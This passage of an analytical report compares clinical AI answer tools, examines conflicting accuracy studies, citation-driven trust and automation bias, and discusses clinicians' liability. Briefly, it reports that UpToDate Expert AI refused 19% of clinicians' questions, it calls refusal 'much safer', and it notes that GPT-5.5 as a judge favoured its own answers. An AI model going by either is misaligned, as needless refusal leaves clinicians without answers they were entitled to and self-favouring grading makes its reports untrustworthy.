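Publishers that supply content to these tools also gain if the tools succeed, and their editors decide which studies of the tools to print. *JAMA* supplies content to OpenEvidence and published the large study of how clinicians use it. The NEJM agreement covers *NEJM AI*, a journal that publishes research on medical AI.

The licence does not appear to have silenced criticism in *JAMA*. Jeannot notes that the editorial published with the usage study warned readers not to treat a citation as validation, and EBSCO's complaint about drug advertising draws on a *JAMA* article that discussed OpenEvidence. A journal should still disclose its licence alongside any study of a tool it supplies with content, just as an author should declare a payment from a drug company.

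## How accurate are the answers, and why do studies disagree?

In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. In the first, GPT, Gemini and Claude all beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the second, doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of GPT, Gemini and Claude on every measure.

### The NYU study

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published the first study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the reviewers' objections, the researchers' replies and much of the detail. The NYU team used three sets of questions:

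- 500 from MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.
- 500 from HealthBench, a public set of realistic health conversations built by OpenAI. Each has a rubric, a list of points for which an answer earns marks. Three language models did the marking by majority vote.
- 100 that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which tool had written them.

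The general-purpose models did better than the specialised clinical tools on all three. On the clinicians' own questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate Expert AI. The AI Overview that Google shows above its search results scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical tools. All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

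The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models, reported scores on public tests. On MedQA, GPT-5 scored 96.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, where GPT-5 scored 97.0% and OpenEvidence 74.3%.

### The preference study

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June, and 187 from HealthBench as a check.

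The judges were 149 practising US physicians. They compared two unlabelled answers side by side for questions from their own specialties, and chose the better answer or called a tie on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. They made 1,156 comparisons on the OpenEvidence questions.

Feng and colleagues report the results as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

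Suppose a tool's answers win 9 of 20 comparisons, lose 4 and tie 7. Its win difference is (9 − 4) / 20, or 25 percentage points, although it won fewer than half of the comparisons. Win difference ranges from −100 (all losses) to 100 (all wins).

OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. On the other four measures, OpenEvidence scored between 26 and 39 points. Many of the accuracy preferences were mild. When the researchers counted only answers rated "much better" as wins, OpenEvidence's lead fell to 9.6 points. Even against GPT-5.5, the weakest of the four, about two in five accuracy comparisons were ties.

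| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, through a browser | OpenEvidence, through a direct software connection |
| Clinicians' questions | 100, sent to NYU's version of GPT | 620, sent to OpenEvidence |
| Judges of those questions | 12 physicians, with no known matching to specialty | 149 physicians, matched to specialty |
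| Method of judging | A score from 1 to 4 for each answer | A choice between two answers |
| Appearance of answers | As each tool formats them | Identical formatting |
| Preferred tools | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

### Sources of the disagreement

Newer general-purpose models cannot explain the reversal. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on clinicians' questions in the first and clearly lost to OpenEvidence in the second. The second study used newer versions of GPT and Claude, and they still lost. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but it gives no version numbers. Its answers to the public tests in the NYU study apparently dated from September 2025, five months before the team queried the general-purpose models.

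The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Each study drew its real questions from the users of one competitor, and in each study that competitor's side won. Clinicians learn what a tool does well and send it that kind of question. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, says he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

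Palmer also reports that the NYU questions were short, while those in the second study were far longer. This is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than a sentence.

Both teams used HealthBench, so it is a better test of how much the questions matter. The NYU team found that OpenEvidence did worse than the general-purpose models, while Feng and colleagues found it ahead by 14.1 points on accuracy. That is smaller than its 24.7-point lead on OpenEvidence's own questions, as expected if familiar questions help. But the two studies disagree on questions from the same collection, so much of the difference must come from how the researchers obtained and judged the answers.

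The NYU team had no access to OpenEvidence's API, which lets software send questions directly, so it typed every question into the website by hand. Feng and colleagues had API access. A third group tested several clinical products both ways and got worse results by hand in every case, although the dates of the tests also differed. The NYU team may therefore have tested a weaker version of OpenEvidence. Clinicians normally use the website or app too, so that version may be closer to what they get.

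Formatting also matters. OpenEvidence's lowest score from the NYU physicians was for clarity, at 2.84. Feng and colleagues did not ask about clarity, and they displayed all answers in the same format to hide which tool had written them. This improves blinding but also removes some of what the NYU physicians disliked. Clarity does not fully explain OpenEvidence's low overall score, however. If that score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general-purpose models' overall scores.

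UpToDate Expert AI's low average may partly reflect caution. It refused to answer 19% of the NYU clinicians' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models. A refusal inconveniences the clinician but is much safer than a wrong answer. If every refusal received the minimum score of 1, the tool's other responses averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. If refusals averaged 2, the other responses averaged about 3.4.

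Answer length affected the doctors' preferences. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy win difference was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and 2.1 when it was longer. All four tools had positive accuracy scores when their answers were longer than their opponent's. Longer answers may contain more correct information, or they may just look more thorough. Length explains much of GPT-5.5's last place, but it doesn't explain why OpenEvidence came first, because OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

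Language models also make unreliable judges, which weakens the NYU team's HealthBench result. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the doctors' (−0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1). But the NYU markers had rubrics, which should limit such favouritism. Feng and colleagues found that the model judges generally agreed with the doctors on which tool was best, so favouritism alone is unlikely to have reversed the NYU result.

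### How far the doctors agreed with one another

Doctors in both studies often disagreed about individual answers. Agreement among the NYU physicians was only 0.10 to 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, though their scores were usually within one point of each other. In the second study, Cohen's kappa, which is read the same way, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five measures and 0.09 for verifiability.

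Doctors who saw the same pair of answers agreed on which was easier to verify barely more than expected by chance (kappa 9%), so they were probably judging different things. OpenEvidence's 26.2-point lead on verifiability could still reflect a real preference, because averaging hundreds of ratings reduces the noise in individual ones.

In the main analysis, the doctors rated source quality and verifiability from the text of the answers, without references, so they had little basis for those ratings. When a separate group saw the references, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability rose to 59.7 points. That result is more relevant to practice, but Feng and colleagues treated it as secondary because the references may have revealed which tool wrote each answer.

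The doctors also had little time to verify anything. Half of the comparisons took 127 seconds or less, including reading two answers and giving five ratings. The result shows which answers looked easier to verify. Measuring how easy they are to verify would require timing doctors as they check claims against the sources.

### Test leakage and conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence's main scientific objection to the NYU study was test leakage. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general-purpose model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that his company had chosen not to train on them. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, added that language models tend to give higher marks to answers from similar models.

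The journal's reviewers had raised much the same problems. In the first version of the study, no physicians judged the answers. GPT-4.1 was the only marker for one test, which OpenAI had built and an OpenAI model won. In response, the NYU team replaced the single marker with a panel and added the 100 clinicians' questions, which had never been public. The general-purpose models won on those too, so leakage cannot explain the whole result. One reviewer was still uneasy about models marking their own answers, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence.

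TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that in September OpenEvidence announced a new model called Darwin with a perfect score on MedQA. Advertising this score is inconsistent with the company's dismissal of the test in July. Darwin is a research preview that ordinary users cannot access, so its score does not show how accurate their answers are.

OpenEvidence also accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. It said team members had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. Spichak reports that the team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025.

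NYU has its own medical language model, so the concern is reasonable whether or not the team broke a disclosure rule. Oermann also had a more direct interest, disclosed in the first version, because he consulted for Google, the maker of Gemini. Neither interest shows that the scores are wrong. NYU has published only a sample of the questions. It could answer part of the criticism by releasing all 100 questions and answers, with any patient details removed, so that others could judge them again.

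OpenEvidence was much more involved in the second study. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers works for the company, although Patel and Jena also wrote the *JAMA* usage study with OpenEvidence staff. The researchers fixed the statistical plan in advance, analysed the results without knowing which tool was which, and publicly released the questions, answers and ratings.

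These safeguards do less to prevent bias in the sample than in the analysis. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders gave the tool a larger lead on accuracy (33.8 points) than other physicians did (22.6), so familiarity may have contributed to the lead but cannot fully explain it. The effect of the low response rate is harder to assess, because nobody knows how the other 98.8% would have judged the answers.

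### A test of potential harm

Independent researchers at Stanford and Harvard provide better evidence on safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) describes a test built from 100 written requests for advice from general physicians to specialists, plus 1,000 variations. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

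The revised study included four specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, AMBOSS and Glass Health. UpToDate Expert AI did not take part. If a doctor followed the specialised tools' advice directly, 2.9% to 5.4% of cases had the potential for severe harm, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models and 37% for doing nothing. These results support Feng and colleagues' finding more than the NYU team's, though a request for specialist advice is usually harder than a literature question.

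In more than 80% of the severe errors, the advice left out something important. Similarly, 12 of the notes that the NYU physicians attached to low scores for OpenEvidence concerned a missing safety point, and only 4 concerned a factual error. Checking the references will not reveal a missing warning, because the answer contains no sentence about it to check.

The companies quickly used the results in their marketing. Doximity announced that its tool had outranked OpenEvidence, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed first place for AMBOSS's tool. The differences between the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, so the study supports neither claim.

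In *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026), Nadler said that a rigorous study would not let AI systems with perfect memories ask for "re-tests". The researchers had checked for memorisation by keeping some cases private. They deliberately gave two models the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed that pattern.

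### Trials with doctors

The comparisons so far cover only the tools' answers, but in practice a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran a randomised study with 101 US general physicians. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases: two using conventional resources without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, in both the GPT-5.4 and free-choice conditions. The gain was modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, largely because they often left out good suggestions the AI had made. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. The difference in plan quality was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but the physicians chose whether to use it, so that comparison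 was not randomised.

A higher score does not always mean a lower risk of harm. *Better Together* (2025), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, describes an earlier randomised trial of GPT-4 in which doctors using the model made better management decisions than doctors without it, but the potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups.

Both trials used general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence about OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. A small randomised trial comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-4 enrolled 41 participants and finished in December 2025, according to Tundra Space's *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions*. The trial's results do not seem to have appeared yet.

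### Why none of these figures is an error rate

Clinicians want to know how often an answer will be wrong in a way that matters, but exam scores do not measure this. A MedQA question contains all the necessary facts and lists the one correct answer among its options. A physician treating a patient on dialysis has none of these advantages and may forget to mention the dialysis. A tool that scores 96% on MedQA could therefore be wrong more or less than 4% of the time in a clinic, depending on what clinicians ask.

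Preferences are an even less direct measure of error rates because they are relative. Doctors may prefer two tools equally often, giving a win difference of zero, whether both are wrong in 2% of answers or in 30%. OpenEvidence's lead of 24.7 points shows that doctors thought its answers were more accurate than the others, but not how accurate any of them were.

Comparing answers with a trusted summary is a closer measure of accuracy. About one in six GPT-4 answers lacked a key point or was wrong when compared with Vanderbilt librarians' own summaries, while OpenEvidence's answers covered only about half of the facts in Cochrane reviewers' conclusions. These results don't show which tool is more accurate, because the questions differed and the first study counted complete answers while the second counted individual facts. Such figures are also a poor guide to how serious the errors are. A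 missing detail about a study's design matters much less than the dangerously high dose reported by UW–Madison School of Pharmacy.

To measure the error rate at the bedside, researchers would need a random sample of questions exactly as clinicians typed them, answers from the version those clinicians used, and specialists with time to check each answer against the evidence and grade the seriousness of any mistake. OpenEvidence could supply such a sample, since it has already given researchers 3,600 of its users' questions. Harm to patients would also depend on how often clinicians notice errors, and they would notice fewer because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong.

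None of the studies described here measured what happened to patients. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early studies of the tool, describes the evidence as heterogeneous. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that the evidence is insufficient to claim that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes. Rodman considers this less of a failing, because nobody expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself. That is a fair defence of a tool that only looks things up, but it is weaker when doctors ask which treatment to give.

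Measuring outcomes is difficult partly because the tools change before a long trial can finish. Nadler suggests comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Researchers would have to allow for other differences between hospitals, since those that adopt a tool early may also have more staff or healthier patients. OpenEvidence has begun signing contracts with hospitals, which should make such comparisons easier than when doctors signed up individually.

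## Do citations lead clinicians to trust the right answers?

References should help clinicians notice wrong answers, but they can also make a wrong answer look reliable. They make patients safer only if they raise clinicians' confidence in correct answers more than in wrong ones.

### What clinicians read and what they skip

In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 US clinicians, half of them trainees, who thought aloud while using language models on two complex cases of infection in transplant patients. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up a fact, such as a dose or a contraindication. In 70%, they scanned the answer for a keyword or number instead of reading it in full. One was looking only for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". Participants typically stopped reading once they found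 what they wanted, even when the answer went on to discuss alternatives.

Scanning saves time, but a clinician who scans for a dose may miss a warning about kidney failure two sentences later. Scanning also favours confirmation, because a reader looking for agreement will stop at the first sign of it. The percentages come from only 12 people with an average age of 33, so they illustrate how clinicians read and are not estimates for the whole profession.

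Clinicians describe themselves as more careful. In April 2026 the market research firm ZoomRx surveyed 70 US specialists in blood diseases and cancer for *Physicians Prefer AI at Critical Decision Moments*. Among those with less than 11 years in practice, 69% said they always or usually cross-checked AI output against other sources, compared with 56% of those with 11 to 20 years. ZoomRx's explanation is that younger doctors start their research with AI, while mid-career doctors use it later to confirm what they have found. But the groups had only 31 and 23 members, and the gap would have closed if three more mid-career doctors had said they always or usually cross-checked. The firm also advises drug companies on how often their brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits from showing that doctors use these tools when they choose treatments.

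The same doctors ranked medical AI platforms sixth of 13 sources for trust, but named them joint first, with references such as UpToDate, for comparing treatments. The larger surveys also found that doctors used AI despite limited trust in it.

Knowing that an answer came from a machine doesn't seem to make doctors judge it more strictly. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians put 25 clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence and rated the answers. The same physicians later rated answers without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Median scores were similar in the two stages (p = 0.90), which gives no sign of a strong prejudice for or against AI, though it doesn't prove the ratings were equal. The physicians' satisfaction also was not related to the quality of the citations, so a hospital can't use doctors' satisfaction as evidence that a tool cites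 well.

The available figures on how often people open cited sources come from general users. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that participants in its user study hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT's references had the most engagement, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. Clinicians have stronger reasons to check references than people asking everyday questions, but less time to do so.

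### Experiments on references and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 online participants, who were not selected for medical knowledge. Each participant asked ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers attached zero, one or five references to each answer. Some participants saw relevant web pages as references, while others saw random pages from other people's questions.

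Participants trusted answers with references more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five references no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random references less than answers with relevant ones, so they noticed the references' quality to some extent. But they checked references in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over a reference to see its web address. When participants checked a random reference, they trusted the answer about as much as one without references (7.55 and 7.73).

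In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, checking citations was associated with lower trust in the answers. Suspicious people may check more, or checking may reveal a poor source and reduce trust, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The researchers also did not record whether the answers were correct, so they could not tell whether trust was warranted.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval-augmented tool called CORA and tested it with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the text of its sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

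Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, so on balance the tool helped. The table covers the decisions in which only CORA or only the physician was right at first.

| Physician's rating of the sources | CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician gave up the right answer |
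|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When physicians saw support in the sources, they were 43 percentage points more likely to accept a correction and 57 points more likely to give up a right answer. Apparent support therefore increased deference to wrong advice at least as much as to right advice.

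The physicians' ratings were still informative. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician saw support (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when the physician saw none (50 of 75). Accepting an answer that seems well supported is therefore usually the right decision, but when such an answer is wrong, the physician is much less likely to reject it.

These physicians saw the sources on the screen, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate each one before continuing. Even so, they sometimes accepted a passage about the right disease or drug as proof of a wrong answer. Besides opening the source, then, clinicians have to judge whether the passage establishes the claim or merely concerns the same subject.

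The finding about wrong answers rests on 48 decisions, and only 23 of them involved apparent support. The 95% confidence interval for keeping the right answer in those 23 is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly vary the references or include a group that saw none. Some physicians may have found CORA's answer convincing for other reasons and then rated its sources generously. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or no references.

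### How often wrong advice overrides a right judgment

Automation bias also occurs when an AI tool gives no references. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and on those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

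Explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite another randomised study in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced participants' accuracy even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

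In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of tissue samples, pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although the resulting mistakes appeared to be larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. Counted the same way, physicians using CORA switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3% of decisions (23 of 736), but they gave way in 35% of the cases in which they were right and CORA was wrong (17 of 48). The 3% shows how often harm occurs with a fairly accurate tool, while the 35% shows how well clinicians protect patients when the tool fails.

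In the mammogram and tissue studies, the evidence was an image that readers could examine directly. In a literature search, the clinician depends on the tool for the evidence as well as the conclusion, which could make errors harder to resist. But clinicians can consult another source, which Chanda and colleagues asked their participants not to do.

### Why a citation is not validation

*Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*, an October 2026 *JAMA* editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross, argues that a citation is not validation. According to Jeannot's summary in *OpenEvidence*, the editors reason that a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the paper correctly or that the paper's findings apply to the patient.

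A physician can confirm every number from a real trial and still have no evidence for treating a patient on dialysis if the trial excluded such patients. Clinicians still have to judge whether a trial fits their patient, even when the references are good.

References don't guarantee accuracy in articles written by people either. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*, cite a meta-analysis that found errors in about one in four citations in medical journals, long before generative AI. That figure includes small inaccuracies, but it weakens any claim that citations were reliable before AI. Unlike an AI answer, however, a journal article has reviewers and many readers who may notice a mistake.

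In *Searching*, a teaching note for emergency doctors, Schenkel (2025) draws on work by the information researcher Olof Sundin to argue that people who once expected a search to return documents now expect answers. Readers can weigh the reputation of a document's authors and publisher before believing it, but with an AI answer they see the conclusion first and have to work back to the people responsible for the evidence.

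The editors are also concerned about training. Nonalgorithmic reports that residents and fellows used OpenEvidence at 1.84 times their share of the workforce. Ready-made summaries might help them learn faster, or might replace the effort that builds clinical judgment. Nobody yet knows which, and it matters for checking because today's trainees will later be the experienced readers expected to catch errors.

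### Why checking is weakest outside one's own specialty

Clinicians ask many questions about fields other than their own, where they are less likely to suspect that a recommendation is wrong and check it. Those who open the cited paper may not know which exclusion or side effect to look for. They are also less likely to know of a conflicting trial that the answer left out.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, supports this account. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, it reports, and people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias among the more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among the less advanced. The sample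 is small, and expertise reduces the danger but does not remove it, since the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still lost much of their accuracy.

Some tools also omit references on the questions that most need them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found 327 overviews with no references. Overviews were less likely to include references as questions became longer, more complex and riskier. AI Overviews serve the general public, so specialised clinical tools may behave differently.

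A simple calculation shows how much the reader matters. If a tool gives *N* answers, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reader catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

errors left = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose 5% of a tool's answers contain an error that matters (an illustrative figure, not an estimate for any product). Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong. A reader who catches 80% of these errors would miss 10, while a reader who catches 30% would miss 35, three and a half times as many, even though the tool is equally accurate for both.

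If clinicians catch 80% of errors within their specialty and 30% outside it, the number they miss depends on their mix of questions. An oncologist, with 35% of questions outside the specialty, would miss about 19 errors per 1,000 answers, and an emergency physician, with 88% outside, would miss about 32. These catch rates are assumptions, but not extreme ones. Physicians who already knew the right answer kept it 92% of the time when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer, but only 35% of the time when they saw support for it. Clinicians who ask about an unfamiliar field often don't know the right answer beforehand.

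By the same formula, a more accurate tool could leave readers with more undetected errors. If its makers halved the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but its polished answers and references reduced the catch rate from 80% to 30%, the reader would miss 17 or 18 errors per 1,000 instead of 10. No study shows that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to measure what readers do with a tool's mistakes as well as how many it makes, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

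### Remedies

**The Atomic Sentence Method.** Liu and colleagues taught health professionals in Taiwan a procedure for writing from AI-assisted literature searches:

1. Choose papers, read them to judge their quality, and upload them to Google's NotebookLM.
2. Have it draft statements of no more than 25 words, each complete enough to understand without the surrounding text.
3. Label each statement with its author, year, page and role (background, method, finding or limitation).
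4. Score it on a nine-point scale for qualities such as relevance, completeness and conciseness.
5. Compare it with the original PDF, to confirm that the source exists and supports the statement.
6. Discard any statement that fails, without trying to repair it, and write only from those that remain.

The method should help with the failures described so far. A short statement contains few claims, so a source is less likely to support only part of it. The page number makes it quick to compare the statement with its source. In the dialysis case, the label for limitations would prompt the writer to record that the trial excluded such patients.

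The only results concern teaching the method. Eighteen professionals from four hospital campuses attended a two-day workshop of about 16 hours in December 2025, with no comparison group. All finished it, the median satisfaction score was 10 out of 10, and 11 improved their research question. Liu and colleagues clearly state that they did not measure whether the method makes citations more accurate. They also did not count the discarded statements, although a count would have given a rough estimate of how many errors the check catches. The method is too slow to use during an appointment and is better suited to a hospital group writing a local guideline, where many clinicians will rely on each sentence.

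A tool can print the supporting passage beside each claim so that the reader doesn't have to open the paper. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites studies in which general users often ignored links but paid more attention to evidence built into the page, for example in a dropdown. In the CORA experiment, however, physicians often accepted wrong answers even with highlighted passages in front of them. Quotations make checking easier, but clinicians still need the knowledge to judge them, and the Johns Hopkins test showed that a genuine quotation may omit the dose or timing a clinician needs. Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should also indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, but nobody has yet tested whether such a label helps doctors.

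Rahdari and colleagues found that the clinicians in their study disliked stated uncertainty, even though an honest estimate should help them see when to check an answer. When a mock-up displayed percentages, one said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Another responded to a ranked list by asking which option the model would choose. In one session the model's output included "moderate-quality evidence", the kind of label used in GRADE, and participants found such wording no more helpful for deciding. These reactions suggest that features such as OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade may not help clinicians decide, but the study was a simulation with only 12 clinicians, and Pennic reports no test of the feature's effect on decisions. A specific warning, such as "none of these trials included patients on dialysis", might work better than a number or a grade because the clinician would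 know what to do next.

An opinion piece on the site of Doximity, which competes with OpenEvidence, argues that a clinical tool should decline to answer when its answer would be unreliable. But this could mean refusing often. CORA searched up to three times for each question and judged the evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 dermatology questions. A tool that refused the rest would be safe but not very useful. CORA searched only a textbook and 72 guidelines for those questions, so a tool that searches millions of papers should need to refuse far less often. Refusal may also send clinicians to a general-purpose model that answers everything. Researchers have counted refusals but have not shown whether clinicians who receive them make better decisions.

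Forming a view before reading an AI tool's answer may help clinicians judge it. In the later part of Rahdari and colleagues' study, five clinicians had to write their question to the model as a note to an imaginary specialist. They examined the answers more critically than the seven who had typed whatever they liked, and checked whether the model had understood the main problem. The groups were small and not randomised. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so the order may matter less than whether clinicians have their own view to compare with the tool's.

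Librarians are good at the checks that clinicians find slow, such as locating the full text and finding trials that an answer omitted. A hospital could have them check answers to its most common questions in advance and publish the results for staff, so that each check could help many patients. Librarians have evaluated AI tools in several studies, but no trial seems to have tested whether their help reduces the errors that clinicians act on.

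A hospital can audit a tool by having specialists check its answers to a random sample of clinicians' questions. The sample must be fairly large, because if the specialists find no serious errors in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 answers and 1% for 300. The audit should also test how well staff judge the answers. In a training session, they could review answers with some planted errors, and the hospital could record how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject. Rejections matter because the physicians who used CORA ignored its correct advice in 36% of the cases in which they had started with a wrong answer. Whether such audits lead to safer care is untested.

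### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Trials give only weak evidence that AI tools save much time, which weakens the obvious objection to most of these remedies, that checking uses up the time saved. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without averaged 565, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI, a Conversational Agent* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a literature search assistant improved practising physicians' answers with no clear change in response time. The benefit of AI in these trials was mostly better answers,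 and checking protects that benefit.

Checking every answer would also be manageable for the average OpenEvidence user. Active users asked an average of 39.5 questions each in June 2026, so at three minutes per check, verification would take about two hours a month, or less than six minutes per working day. It would not be manageable for someone who asks twenty questions during a shift, and three minutes is hard to find in a fifteen-minute appointment.

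Selective checking is therefore reasonable if clinicians have a better basis than suspicion for choosing which answers to check. An answer is worth checking if it would change a patient's treatment and the subject is outside the clinician's specialty. It is also worth checking if it changed the clinician's mind, because a wrong answer may have replaced a right one. Physicians using CORA switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 18% of decisions, so this second rule would leave most answers unchecked. It works only for clinicians who had a view before they asked, and it misses mistakes that the clinician had already made and the tool repeats.

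## What is a clinician answerable for after relying on an AI answer?

If a clinician acts on a wrong AI answer without checking it and this injures a patient, the patient can sue for negligence. The clinician's licensing body can also investigate, even if no one was injured. Courts have not developed a separate test for AI literature search tools, so they would probably treat an AI answer much like any other source the clinician relied on.

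### Negligence, applied to one prescription

Suppose the emergency physician asks an AI tool what dose of a blood thinner to give the 74-year-old man on dialysis. The tool states a dose and cites a real trial, but the trial excluded people on dialysis. The physician prescribes that dose without opening the paper, and a month later the man has a serious bleed.

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the physician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic framework in American and German law. In both countries the burden of proof generally rests with the patient.

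Duty and harm are easy to prove here. The duty arose when the physician took on the man's care, and the bleed is an injury. If a pharmacist had caught the wrong dose before the man took it, the man would have no claim, however careless the prescription was.

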